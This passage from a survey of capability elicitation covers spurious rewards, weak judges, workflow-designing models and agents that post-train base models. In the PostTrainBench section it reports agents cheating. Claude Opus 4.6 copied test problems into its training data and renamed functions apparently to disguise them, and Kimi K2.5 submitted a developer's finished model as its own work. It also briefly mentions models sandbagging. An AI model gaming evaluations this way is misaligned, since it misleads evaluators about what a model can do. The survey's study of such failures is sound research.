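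Wu and colleagues then trained the model on randomly generated arithmetic that it could not have seen. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards gave at best small, unstable gains, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. The correct reward gave partial credit for near misses, so it carried more information than a right-or-wrong score. They also point out that the model does much better on MATH-500 when the prompt omits the official chat format. Much of the apparent gain from training disappears when measured from that higher starting point. An evaluator who used the official format would have underestimated what the model could do before training, and then counted a correction of the format as new skill.

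Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions postdate the models' training data, fit this. Rewards based on true answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. In their revised abstract, from February 2026, they accept that large gains on Qwen models can arise without any improvement in capability.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) found that training with wrong answers made the model assign higher probability to MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the text as a whole. They identified layers where the model appeared to switch to retrieving a stored answer, and could strengthen or suppress the effect by adjusting particular neurons there. On LiveMathBench, the model improved slightly, and on the same questions, whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They attribute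 this to better formatting or to training bringing out latent abilities.

Contamination may not be the whole explanation. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) got gains from random rewards on a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model, even with clipping switched off. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% before training became unstable. A smaller Qwen model that may also have been contaminated didn't gain as much. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model's strength matters more than contamination. They argue that when most of a model's attempts are already right, random rewards divert less credit from correct answers to wrong ones, so training does less damage and is more likely to help. But they also report contamination on MATH-500 in both the Llama model's base and its teacher. Their comparison shows that contamination isn't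 enough to produce the gains, but it doesn't show that the gains occur without it.

If a strong model improves after training on an elicitor's labels, she should train another copy on random labels as a control. Only the difference between the two copies' results reflects her judgement. She also can't control what random rewards bring out. In Qwen they strengthened habits that happened to help on this test, and in Llama they often made performance worse.

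### Wrong drafts and right answers

*Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (Deng, May 2026) reports that a smaller model's mistakes can help train a larger one. Deng trained Mathstral-7B by reinforcement learning while showing it wrong solutions that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had written for different problems. Deng hypothesizes that the model tends to patch a wrong draft of the same problem and copy a correct one, but has to reason for itself when the draft is wrong and irrelevant.

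Although the drafts were wrong, Mathstral's reward was based on known correct answers, with 1 for a matching final answer and 0 otherwise. Its MATH-500 score rose from 54.2% to 72.0%, compared with 70.8% after ordinary training with the same reward and no drafts. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from training against correct answers, and the drafts added about one point.

Calling the draft model "weaker" is also questionable, because it solved 3.8% of AIME 2025 problems per attempt, while Mathstral solved 0.8% before training. The draft model was smaller but had more training in mathematics.

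Deng makes a larger claim about *coverage*, the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. With 1,024 attempts per problem, coverage on AIME 2025 was 72.6% after training with mismatched drafts, 66.9% after training without drafts and 58.4% for the original model. Deng takes this as a sign that the method extends what the model can do. However, every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 64%. Coverage at that many attempts therefore can't distinguish a model that solves problems from one that produces many different numbers. On AIME 2024, training without drafts also did better than training with mismatched drafts.

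Deng also examined the reasoning behind 239 answers that the check had marked correct, from trained and untrained models, and found it faulty in 96.7% of them. At least one gain looks real, though. On an AIME 2026 problem about counting divisors, the original Mathstral failed in all 4,096 attempts, while the model trained with mismatched drafts got the answer 74 times, and the solution Deng reproduces is a valid derivation.

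## Picking out correct answers with a weaker judge

An elicitor can also ask the model the same question many times and have a judge, either herself or another model, pick out the good answers. This is the simplest version of the case for weak elicitors, since it needs no demonstrations or further training. It works if at least one answer is correct and the judge can find it.

### What a judge's mistakes cost

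Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, which is practical when the answers are short.

Now let the judge accept a share t of the right answers (its true acceptance rate) and a share f of the wrong ones (its false acceptance rate). A share pt of all attempts is both right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted anyway. Therefore

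share of accepted answers that are right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

A judge that accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones will probably accept all of the roughly 3 right answers among the 3,000 attempts. It will also accept about 150 wrong ones, so only about 2% of the answers it accepts will be right. If the model succeeded 30% of the time instead, the same judge would accept about 855 right answers and 105 wrong ones, so about 89% of the accepted answers would be right.

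So an imperfect judge is good enough for an ability the model shows often, but dangerous abilities may show up only rarely. A model that produces a working attack once in 1,000 attempts is still useful to an attacker who can try them all. An evaluator with a slow but reliable check, such as an expert's time, can use the judge to cut 3,000 answers to about 153 before checking them. Without such a check, she learns almost nothing, because a model with no ability at all would get about 150 answers accepted, give or take 12 by chance. She would need roughly 235,000 attempts before the difference reached two standard deviations, and she would have to know the judge's false acceptance rate to within a tenth of a percentage point.

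For half the accepted answers to be right, the judge's false acceptance rate has to be about as low as the model's success rate. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the judge can accept only about one in 1,000 wrong answers. A program that checks formal proofs can meet that standard, but few other judges come close.

Drawing more attempts doesn't get around this. As Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), resampling can't lower the false acceptance rate, so accuracy has a ceiling whatever the computing budget. When wrong answers carry a cost, they found that the best number of attempts was often below ten. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula for someone who submits one accepted answer at random. If s is the share of all attempts that the judge accepts, then

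chance that the submitted answer is right = (pt/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^k]

In the one-in-1,000 example, this chance is 1.8% after 60 attempts and 1.9% after 3,000, while coverage rises from 6% to 95%. The extra attempts produce right answers that the elicitor almost never picks. If she fine-tuned the model on the accepted answers instead, most of her training examples would be wrong.

The coverage formula overestimates the benefit of further attempts when p is an average success rate, because p differs from problem to problem. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, solves a problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Iyengar puts the real figure at 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

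### Right answers that go unfound

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew 10,000 answers per problem from the same small model on MATH. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They then tried to pick out the correct answers by majority vote, which takes the most common final answer, and with a reward model trained to score answers. The method that improved most over that range went only from 40.50% to 41.41%. The reward model could have picked out rare correct answers, which a majority vote can't do, but it mostly failed to.

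To check whether the rare right answers were lucky guesses, Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions that had reached the expected answer on GSM8K, the easier set of school word problems. The reasoning was valid in 96 of them, and was usually valid even on problems that the model rarely solved. A better judge would therefore have had valid reasoning to recognise.

Newer models still succeed much more often in several attempts than in one. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench 4, a test of AI agents, allowing five attempts instead of one raises the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 13.0 points and that of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by 20.9. These gains depend on having a reliable way to identify the successful attempts.

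The gap between producing a correct answer and picking it out can look larger than it is. In *Weaver*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen had Llama 3.3 70B answer each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 100 times. At least one answer was right for 82.8% of the questions, but majority voting got only 45.5%, barely more than the 42.9% from taking the first answer. They conclude that the model often "knows" an answer it can't identify. But each question has only four options, so ten blind guesses would include the right one 94% of the time. The much weaker Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one right answer for 95.2% of the questions, more than the larger model, presumably because its answers were more varied. Some of the 37-point gap therefore comes from lucky guesses rather than hidden ability that a judge could recover.

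### Combining weak judges

A natural way to compensate for a weak judge is to use several. On GPQA Diamond, Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that individual judges were right only 43% to 62% of the time. The combined verdict of their thirty-odd judges was right 91% of the time when 20 or more agreed, and 48% of the time when they split evenly.

Choosing the answer with the highest average score from ten top-ranked reward models got 41.3% on GPQA Diamond, slightly worse than using no judge at all. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) presents Weaver, a system that gives more weight to the better judges and identifies them mostly by how often the judges agree with one another.

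A simplified case shows how that is possible. Suppose half the answers are right, and three judges make their mistakes independently, each as often on right answers as on wrong ones. Judges A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. We can calculate each judge's accuracy from these rates without an answer key. Define a judge's edge e as twice its accuracy minus one, so that guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1. Two judges then agree with probability (1 + e₁e₂)/2, so the product of their edges is 0.48 for A and B, 0.32 for A and C, and 0.24 for B and C. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives 0.64, the square of A's edge, so A's edge is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%. The same method gives accuracies of 80% for B and 70% for C.

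The square root could also have been −0.8. Three judges who were wrong 90%, 80% and 70% of the time would agree exactly as often, so the method has to assume that the judges are better than chance. That assumption is uncertain when the task is beyond all of them.

The gains on standard tests were large. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B, some of which differ slightly from those in the group's blog post.

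| Test | First answer | Majority vote of 100 | Weaver's choice from 100 | Coverage at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 78.0% | 83.0% | 93.4% | 98.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.9% | 47.4% | 72.1% | 81.0% |
| MMLU College | 82.6% | 84.1% | 94.9% | 96.0% |
| MMLU Pro | 69.9% | 74.4% | 90.2% | 92.0% |

On GPQA Diamond, Weaver closed about three-quarters of the gap between majority voting and coverage. Its 33 judges were "weak" mainly in the sense of being unreliable, since the largest had 72 billion parameters, about the same size as the model they judged. In a second trial, judges of at most eight billion parameters raised an eight-billion-parameter model's score on the same questions from 30.5% to 47.1%. Neither trial tested whether many small models can judge a much larger one. And when all four options appear among the candidates, picking the best candidate amounts to answering the question,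 so some of the improvement may come from what the judges know about science.

Weaver also needs known answers for 1% of the questions, around five to ten per test, to set its thresholds and estimate how often the model is right. Most elicitors could label that many questions on familiar material. But if the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, ten questions with 100 answers each would contain about one success, which is too few to calibrate Weaver. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report a similar problem on AIMO 2024, a difficult mathematics set with few right answers.

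The other weak point is that the judges' errors may not be independent. On MATH-500, Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers fooled at least six of eight AI judges. If each judge had independently passed 40% of wrong answers, six or more would have passed the same one only about 5% of the time. A mistake that seems plausible to one judge tends to seem plausible to the others, and a vote then makes the wrong answer look more certain. Majority voting lowers the share of accepted answers that are right whenever it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Real judges met that condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, so an elicitor can't assume that a panel will help. She can check on a sample of answers already labeled right or wrong, if she has one.

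### Stronger models make better-hidden mistakes

A judge's false acceptance rate also depends heavily on which model wrote the answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, without showing them the correct answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B, a stronger model from a later generation.

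The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the stronger model's mistakes didn't come from harder problems alone. Zhou and colleagues suggest a different reason, based on individual examples. Weak models contradict themselves, which a judge can notice without understanding the problem well. A strong model that overlooks a case early on tends to reason consistently from there, so the result reads like a good solution.

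In the formula, the false acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83%. Suppose the success rate is 30% and the judge accepts 95% of right answers. The share of accepted answers that are right then falls from 56% to 33%. Accepting every answer would give 30%.

Problem difficulty mostly affects how many right answers the judge accepts. A judge often works out its own answer and compares the two. On a hard problem, its own answer is more likely to be wrong, and it then rejects a right one. An evaluator testing for a rare ability could miss the only correct answer this way.

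A better judge does not always help either. On hard mathematics problems, judging accuracy levelled off at around 65%, where guessing would give 50%, even as the judges got better at mathematics. GPT-4o helped little more than the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest problems, or on answers from strong models. The two judges were close because neither helped much, so this is not good news for weak elicitors. Selection helped most with weak-to-middling models. On fairly easy mathematics problems, with GPT-4o as judge, Gemma2-9B went from 10.3 points behind the larger Gemma2-27B to 2.5 points behind. An elicitor who is testing a model stronger than herself is in the range where selection helps less.

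*Hard2Verify* tests judges on olympiad mathematics, using mostly open-ended problems whose solutions must be correct at every step. Human experts spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and 29 AI judges then marked the same steps. GPT-5 was the best judge, with an average accuracy of 87% across right and wrong steps. The weaker judges accepted nearly everything. Llama-3.3-70B's scores imply that it accepted about 98% of right steps and 90% of wrong ones. About 60% of the steps it accepted were therefore right, compared with 58% of all steps, so its approval was almost no evidence that a step was right.

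This qualifies the encouraging result from the same benchmark, in which three leading models each judged their own steps correctly more often than they had written them correctly. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also the two best judges of individual steps, but Claude Sonnet 4 called most steps correct and was poor at finding the other two models' errors. Someone eliciting a capability with a weak judge may gain more by letting it reason for longer than by collecting more votes from it. Longer reasoning raised the score of gpt-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model, from 59.7 to 70.9, while a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgements barely changed it.

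Jain's *The Self-Verification Cliff* reports the most direct test of a weaker outside judge, though also the smallest. Jain drew eight answers to each of 86 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. GPT-5.4-mini had at least one right answer among its eight on 54.7% of problems, and it picked a right one on 41.9% when it chose for itself. Its choices recovered 36% of the improvement a perfect judge would have made, while Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%. Compared with self-selection, a stronger judge from another model family scored 3.5 points higher, and a weaker one scored 2.3 points lower.

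Those differences amount to three problems and two problems out of 86. They point the same way as the larger studies but would be weak evidence alone. GPT-5.4-mini's figures imply that a single attempt succeeds about 35% of the time, so even after a 2.3-point drop from 41.9%, using the judge would still beat choosing at random. Such a judge could be useful if the elicitor suspects the model of sandbagging and can't trust it to choose among its own answers.

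Jain also found that the stronger of the two models left more right answers unpicked. Training may contribute to this. Chen, Wang and colleagues report in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) that making a model better at solving a task doesn't make it correspondingly better at checking its own answers.

A poor solver can still be a useful judge, however. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, measured how much better a judge does when it picks from another model's answers than when it answers alone. The gain was largest for judges that were poor at answering. This fits the argument for weak elicitors, but the same pattern would also appear if the gain came mostly from the other model's answers being better. Weak judges also had cruder failings. One of them, Phi-3.5, favoured option A on some tests regardless of the content.

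### Comparing answers side by side

A judge that can't tell whether an answer is right may still be able to tell which of two is better. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) tested this on 500 pairs of programs, in which one program passed a hidden set of tests and the other failed. When the judge assessed each program separately, it was right about 96.4% of the working ones and 62.2% of the faulty ones, and it got both right in 59.2% of pairs. When it saw the two together, it picked the working one in 86.2% of pairs. The gap somewhat overstates the advantage of comparison, because random guessing would pick the working program in 50% of pairs but classify both programs correctly in only 25%. The advantage also carries over to whole tasks. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had models compare their own answers in a tournament that pairs answers with similar records, and this beat scoring them one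 at a time by up to 10%.

A judge can compare attempts without a reference answer, but this only picks out a correct answer if the batch contains one. A tournament produces a winner even when every attempt failed, and that winner is just the most convincing failure. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model can do the task at all therefore still has to judge whether a single answer is correct.

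Repeating the comparisons helps only up to a point. Let m be the probability that a judge scores a particular wrong answer at least as high as a particular right one. Buvanesh and colleagues split this error in two:

m = m² + m(1 − m)

The first term is the squared bias, and the second is the variance, which measures how much the verdict changes between tries. A majority vote over many tries will usually be right if the judge misorders a pair 40% of the time, but reliably wrong if it misorders the pair 90% of the time. In their experiments, more computation generally reduced the variance, while the bias fell at first and then levelled off. They estimate that bias would eventually account for 91% to 99% of the error.

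The paper's own method scores random groups of four answers together, and it beat earlier methods by up to 7 points. With 128 attempts, it still fell an average of 14.3 points short of coverage. The models judged their own answers, so each judge was exactly as capable as the model it judged. A weaker outside judge might not share all of a model's blind spots, but it will have others.

### Showing the judge a reference solution

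In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) observe that a model often can't find the flaw in its own wrong solution but can when it sees a correct one, because it then only has to compare the two. They trained Qwen3-8B as a judge to give the same criticism without the correct solution as it gave with it. A second copy of the model then solved hard mathematics problems, revising its work over up to 20 rounds in response to the judge's comments.

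The final success rate was 20.6% with an untrained judge and 27.4% with a trained one. Training also helped smaller judges. The rate was 26.4% with a trained judge of four billion parameters and 21.7% with one of 1.7 billion, slightly higher than with the untrained judge nearly five times its size.

So training can make up for a good deal of weakness in a judge. But besides selecting answers, these judges told the model what was wrong, and comments improved the results even when the researchers supplied perfect verdicts. The training also used reference solutions. Someone using this method doesn't need a solution to the problem at hand, but does need solutions to many similar problems. Experts can supply those for well-studied mathematics, but not for a task that no person has managed.

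Giving the judge a reference answer doesn't always help either. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that AI judges often fail to follow a reference answer that conflicts with what they learned in training. A reference also gives only one right answer when there may be many. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) found that references helped on questions with a single answer but did harm on news summaries. Seeing the original article made a judge's complaints about a summary more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. The judge may have been treating harmless differences from the reference as errors.

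An elicitor with no reference answer can ask the judge to solve the problem first, then use the judge's answer as the standard. According to *Do Before You Judge* (2025), this is most reliable when the judge is good at the task, because a judge that is confident in a wrong answer will mark down right ones. The elicitor therefore again needs the ability it was supposed to do without.

The elicitor may do better to give the judge the material that the answer has to agree with. In one example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an AI assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't give the cost. A judge that saw only this careful-sounding reply passed it three times out of three. Once it could read the passages, one of which gave a price range, it flagged the error. The comparison covered three judges whose prices differed by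 a factor of 10 or more. The worst judge with the source material scored 0.775, while the best without it scored 0.587, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. Supplying a document takes much less skill than writing the answer, but it helps only with errors that contradict the document. A faulty step in a new proof may not contradict any document the elicitor has.

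## AI agents that build prompts, workflows and training for other models

A judge can pick the best of a model's answers, but an elicitor can often get better answers by changing how the model works. For example, she can have it write a program to do arithmetic, or split a long task into parts. A model's *workflow* is the set of prompts, tools and code that organises its work on a task. Designing a workflow is more like making something than judging it, so one might expect a weak elicitor to struggle with it.

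### A small model writes the workflow

Nie, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-for-Strong*, used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open coding model with seven billion parameters, to build workflows for a stronger model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Their method, Weak-for-Strong Harnessing, runs in a loop.

1. The small model reads a description of the task, along with an earlier workflow and its results, and writes down what it would change.
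2. It writes a new workflow as a Python function. The function can send the subject model any prompts, as often as it likes, and can run code that the subject model writes.
3. The function runs on a single problem. If it crashes, the small model gets the error message and up to three chances to fix the bug.
4. The subject model works through a set of practice problems under the new workflow.
5. A program compares the answers with an answer key. The small model receives the accuracy and some of the problems that the subject model got wrong, with their correct answers, and the next round begins.

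Nie and colleagues first trained the small model for this role. In each training round it wrote five workflows, and the most accurate became the starting point for the next round. A workflow scored 1 if it beat every earlier one, 0.5 if it beat only the previous one and 0 otherwise. Training weighted each workflow by e^(score/0.4), so a new best counted about 12 times as much as one that scored 0. The training took about one GPU-hour.

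On GSM Hard, a set of school word problems with awkwardly large numbers, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.6% using the small model's workflow. It scored 52.5% with the best automated baseline, ADAS, even though ADAS used the much larger GPT-4o to design its workflows. When the small model had not had the special training, its workflow produced a score of 60.6%, so the training accounts for 16 points of the 24-point lead over ADAS. GSM Hard was one of the tasks in that training. But in a separate trial, where GPT-3.5-Turbo replaced GPT-4o-mini, the small model was trained only on two other mathematics sets and still beat the best baseline on GSM Hard by 61.8% to 40.6%. Most of the other gains were smaller. The margin was 3.3 points on HumanEval, which tests writing short Python functions and was not part of the training.

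The GSM Hard workflow prompts the subject model five times for a Python program that solves the problem, runs the programs and returns the most common result. Nie and colleagues also tried workflows designed for GPT-4o-mini on two larger models. On GSM Hard, GPT-4o's score rose from 55.0% to 77.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 53.8% to 78.2%. All three models finished within two points of one another. This suggests that they had been losing marks to arithmetic, which the workflow leaves to Python. The models could already turn a word problem into a program, and a workflow designer doesn't need to be better at mathematics than they are to think of asking for one.

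However, the loop checked answers against a key (128 labelled practice problems for GSM Hard), so the small model never had to tell right answers from wrong ones. With a weak judge in place of the key, the loop could just as well have favoured workflows that produce convincing mistakes. Nie and colleagues also note that they didn't test long tasks or the strongest models of the time, and that the gap between designer and subject may widen.

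GPT-4o was a stronger model but still not a good workflow designer. On one mathematics test, 30 rounds of ADAS, in which GPT-4o built each workflow on the results so far, did no better than 30 workflows it wrote independently of one another, so it apparently learned very little from the feedback.

### Workflows that do the subject's work

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models design workflows for GPT-5.4-mini, which was weaker than most of them. The test had 3,900 questions about what people believe and want, such as where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were out of the room. The designing models could practise on 195 other questions with known answers.

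GPT-5.4-mini averaged 48.8% when asked directly. Every workflow built by an AI agent improved on that, with a mean of 76.3%. The best, built by GPT-5.5, reached 91.2%, compared with 93.9% for a workflow designed by human researchers.

The designer's reasoning effort made a large difference. Workflows designed by Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 71.1% when the designer was set to low effort, 79.3% at medium, 80.7% at high and 85.6% at the highest setting. How often a designer checked its work against the practice questions hardly predicted the final score (correlation 0.17), so the designers lacked good ideas more than they lacked feedback. An evaluator who ran Opus 4.7 at low effort and took 71% as GPT-5.4-mini's limit would have underestimated that limit by more than 14 points, even though Opus 4.7 is a much stronger model than GPT-5.4-mini.

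GPT-5.4-mini also designed workflows for itself and gained 17 to 22 points. An elicitor no stronger than the subject can therefore get a good part of the improvement, at least when it has labelled questions to practise on.

Some of this may not have been elicitation. In the best run, program code and fixed rules answered 86% of the questions without relying on GPT-5.4-mini to do the reasoning. In one of Opus 4.7's runs, they answered practically all of the questions and scored 87.9%, so the score reflected almost entirely Opus 4.7's ability, not that of the model being tested. Pasting a French–English dictionary into a translation prompt creates the same problem. Across runs, accuracy rose with the share of questions that code and rules answered (a correlation of 0.72).

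Qian and colleagues found that workflows helped most where the subject model had done worst, and they take this as a sign that the workflows recovered latent competence. But a workflow whose code answered the questions itself would also help most there. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by running the same workflow with a much weaker model, since a nearly unchanged score would mean that the skill is in the workflow.

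The same designers also built workflows for Gemini-3.5-flash, a stronger subject that scored 76.1% without help. In 9 of 20 comparisons, these workflows lowered its accuracy on one of the four groups of questions. On nested beliefs (what one person thinks another person thinks), its average accuracy fell from 82% to 77%, so asking the questions plainly would have shown more of what the model could do.

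### Ten hours to train a small model

An agent that can train the subject model has more ways to improve it than one that can only arrange prompts and code. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a *base model*, which has learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions, and asked them to raise its score on one test as high as possible. Each agent had ten hours, one high-end graphics processor and internet access, but no starter code or training data. The benchmark pairs four base models of about two to four billion parameters with seven tests. The rules forbade training on test questions or submitting a different model. An AI judge checked for violations, and flagged runs received the untrained model's score.

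The best agent in the first version, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The untrained models scored 7.5% when asked directly and 18.1% when the prompt included a few examples. The developers' finished versions of the same models scored 51.1%.

The agent's lead over prompting with a few examples came entirely from *function calling*, which means writing a request to another program in the exact form it requires. The untrained models almost never managed this, but training by Opus 4.6 raised their score to 75.9%. That adds about 5.5 points to the benchmark's weighted average, more than the whole 5.1-point lead. On the other six tests taken together, the trained models did slightly worse than untrained models given examples. On HumanEval, for instance, they scored 24.7%, compared with 31.5% for the untrained models.

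An AI agent far more capable than the model it was training spent up to ten hours on it, yet drew out less capability than a few lines of prompt did. The prompts, which included examples, had the advantage of leaving out the official test's chat format, which base models handle badly. In that format, Qwen3-1.7B scored 8.5% on four-option science questions, where guessing would give 25%. But a format is one of the easier things to train a model to handle. Rank and colleagues expected the models to reach about 30% just by learning to follow instructions and format their answers.

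The gap to 51.1% is harder to interpret. Developers spend thousands of GPU-hours on this stage, and some of that time may go into teaching skills the base model lacked. The agents may have failed to elicit abilities the model already had, or they may not have had time to teach it new ones.

Agents beat the models' own developers on narrow targets. One running on GPT-5.1 Codex Max got Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. An agent also got SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's own version. The developers were building general assistants, while the agents were aiming at a single test whose answers a program could check exactly.

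Delegating elicitation to an agent also creates a risk of false positives. Opus 4.6 performed best but was also flagged most often for cheating, with 12 flags across 84 runs. It copied test problems into its training data and in one case renamed the functions, apparently to disguise them. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished model as its own work. An evaluator who saw only the scores would have credited the base models with abilities they hadn't shown.

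Scores have risen quickly since. The conference version of *PostTrainBench* gives 27.9% for the best agent. In November 2026, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 36.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0% for its own system, which runs on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The paper didn't test GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1, so the best available agents may do better. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four base models.

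| Base models | All seven tests | Function calling | HumanEval | GSM8K | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 1.5 | 12.8 | 20.4 | 1.7 |
| Untrained, with examples in the prompt | 18.1 | 1.7 | 31.5 | 45.0 | 5.1 |
| Trained by Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 75.9 | 24.7 | 41.0 | 5.0 |
| Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | 94.4 | 64.0 | 69.5 | 7.5 |
| Trained by the *TrainExplorer* system | 39.0 | 92.0 | 59.0 | 78.5 | 11.4 |
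| Developers' own versions | 51.1 | 85.0 | 71.5 | 87.0 | 29.2 |

The newer agents do better than prompting with a few examples on all seven tests, but they remain far behind the developers on AIME, the hardest mathematics in the set. Their results showed within the year that 23.2% was not the most that ten hours of training could get from the subject models, which didn't change between the first version and November.

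### Why capable agents stop short

The agents seem weaker at choosing a method than at carrying it out. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined 1,338 attempts at this kind of task, averaging about four training runs and 14 evaluations each. The agents reliably completed the whole process and improved on the base model on every benchmark. In one attempt, Claude Code trained four successive versions of a model and raised its GSM8K accuracy from 10% to 65% within four hours. It then kept adjusting the learning rate, resampling the data and adding passes over it, without changing the method it had started with.

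Lim and colleagues found in *RSI-Prime* (2026) that agents repair their code and rerun training but rarely revise their first strategy in response to the results. In the trials by Rank and colleagues, every agent relied mainly on fine-tuning with demonstrations. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, and then only as a second stage. Most agents also stopped well before the ten hours were up. Anthropic's nine weak-to-strong researchers similarly tended to settle on the same few ideas unless someone gave them different starting points.

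The system in *TrainExplorer* is designed to break this habit. Before any training, one agent searches a library of over 300 research papers and lists methods that might suit the task. The system then changes only the data or only the training at each step, so that it can identify what caused each change in the score. It switched strategy 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. With both running on GLM-5.2, Claude Code scored 31.7% and the new system 39.0%. So the elicitor also needed a good workflow, and without one it failed to elicit at least seven points of performance from the subject models.

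Some agents make more basic mistakes, which could make a capable model look incapable. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier agents that ran several rounds of training on tiny datasets without fixing the setting for the marker that ends an answer, so the trained model didn't stop where it should. Others tried one recipe after another without looking at any wrong answers, or submitted the finished model in the wrong format.

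Training can also fail without any visible mistake. In *Trains but Doesn't Learn*, Ding and Zhan (2026) describe runs in which the training error falls and every monitoring signal looks healthy, but the finished model is no better than the one the agent started with. An evaluator who took the falling error as proof of a serious attempt might conclude that the model couldn't do the task.

Agents can learn to avoid such mistakes. Gao and colleagues collected training sessions by frontier models, threw out those with the bad habits, signs of cheating or no measurable improvement, and fine-tuned a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters on the remaining 324. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, just above the 27.8% that GPT-5.5 got under the same conditions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.4% in the same trials without this training, so the smaller Qwen model still had plenty of room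 to improve. The seven-billion-parameter workflow designer had also overtaken GPT-4o after a little training. Eliciting seems to be a separate skill, which can be stronger or weaker than a model's general ability would suggest. But both small models had a lot of help learning it. The workflow designer was trained with answer keys, and the Qwen model with recordings of stronger agents at work.

### Methods that arrived after the models

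Sometimes nobody has yet thought of the method that an elicitor needs. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020, but Jason Wei and colleagues at Google didn't publish *chain-of-thought prompting* until early 2022. The prompt contains worked examples that spell out the reasoning, and the model then writes out its own steps before answering. This made existing large models much better at word problems without further training. An evaluator who tested these models in 2021, even carefully by the standards of the time, would have underestimated their ability.

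Asking a model to reason in steps now makes much less difference. In trials by Nie and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini scored 39.5% on GSM Hard with step-by-step prompting and 43.0% with five examples in the prompt. Qian and colleagues found that workflows that forced the subject model to reason in steps scored less than one point higher than those that didn't. Developers have presumably trained their models to reason in steps without being asked.

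METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, tried in March 2024 to measure how much a model's abilities can be improved after its initial training. It ran versions of GPT-4 as agents on 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering research questions. The base model, with a short demonstration in its prompt, succeeded on 5% of them. The June 2023 release, which OpenAI had trained further, succeeded on 30% with the same simple workflow. METR saw an improvement of about the same size when it replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

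METR then improved the prompts and added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. It also had the model propose eight actions at every step and let a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, choose among them. These changes raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Two publicly available workflows did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, so an elaborate workflow can bring out less of a model's ability than a simple one.

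METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to improve an agent dramatically once a developer has trained it competently for this kind of work. This is fairly reassuring for anyone testing a finished product, but much less so for anyone, such as a developer, testing a model before that training. Both numbers are open to doubt. METR spent only a day or two on prompting the base model, so 5% is probably too low. It also lacked full access to GPT-4, tried a limited set of techniques on tasks that weren't especially dangerous, and expected that substantial improvement was still possible. Its proposed evaluation procedure therefore adds a safety margin for abilities that later work might unlock, including work by someone who steals the model.

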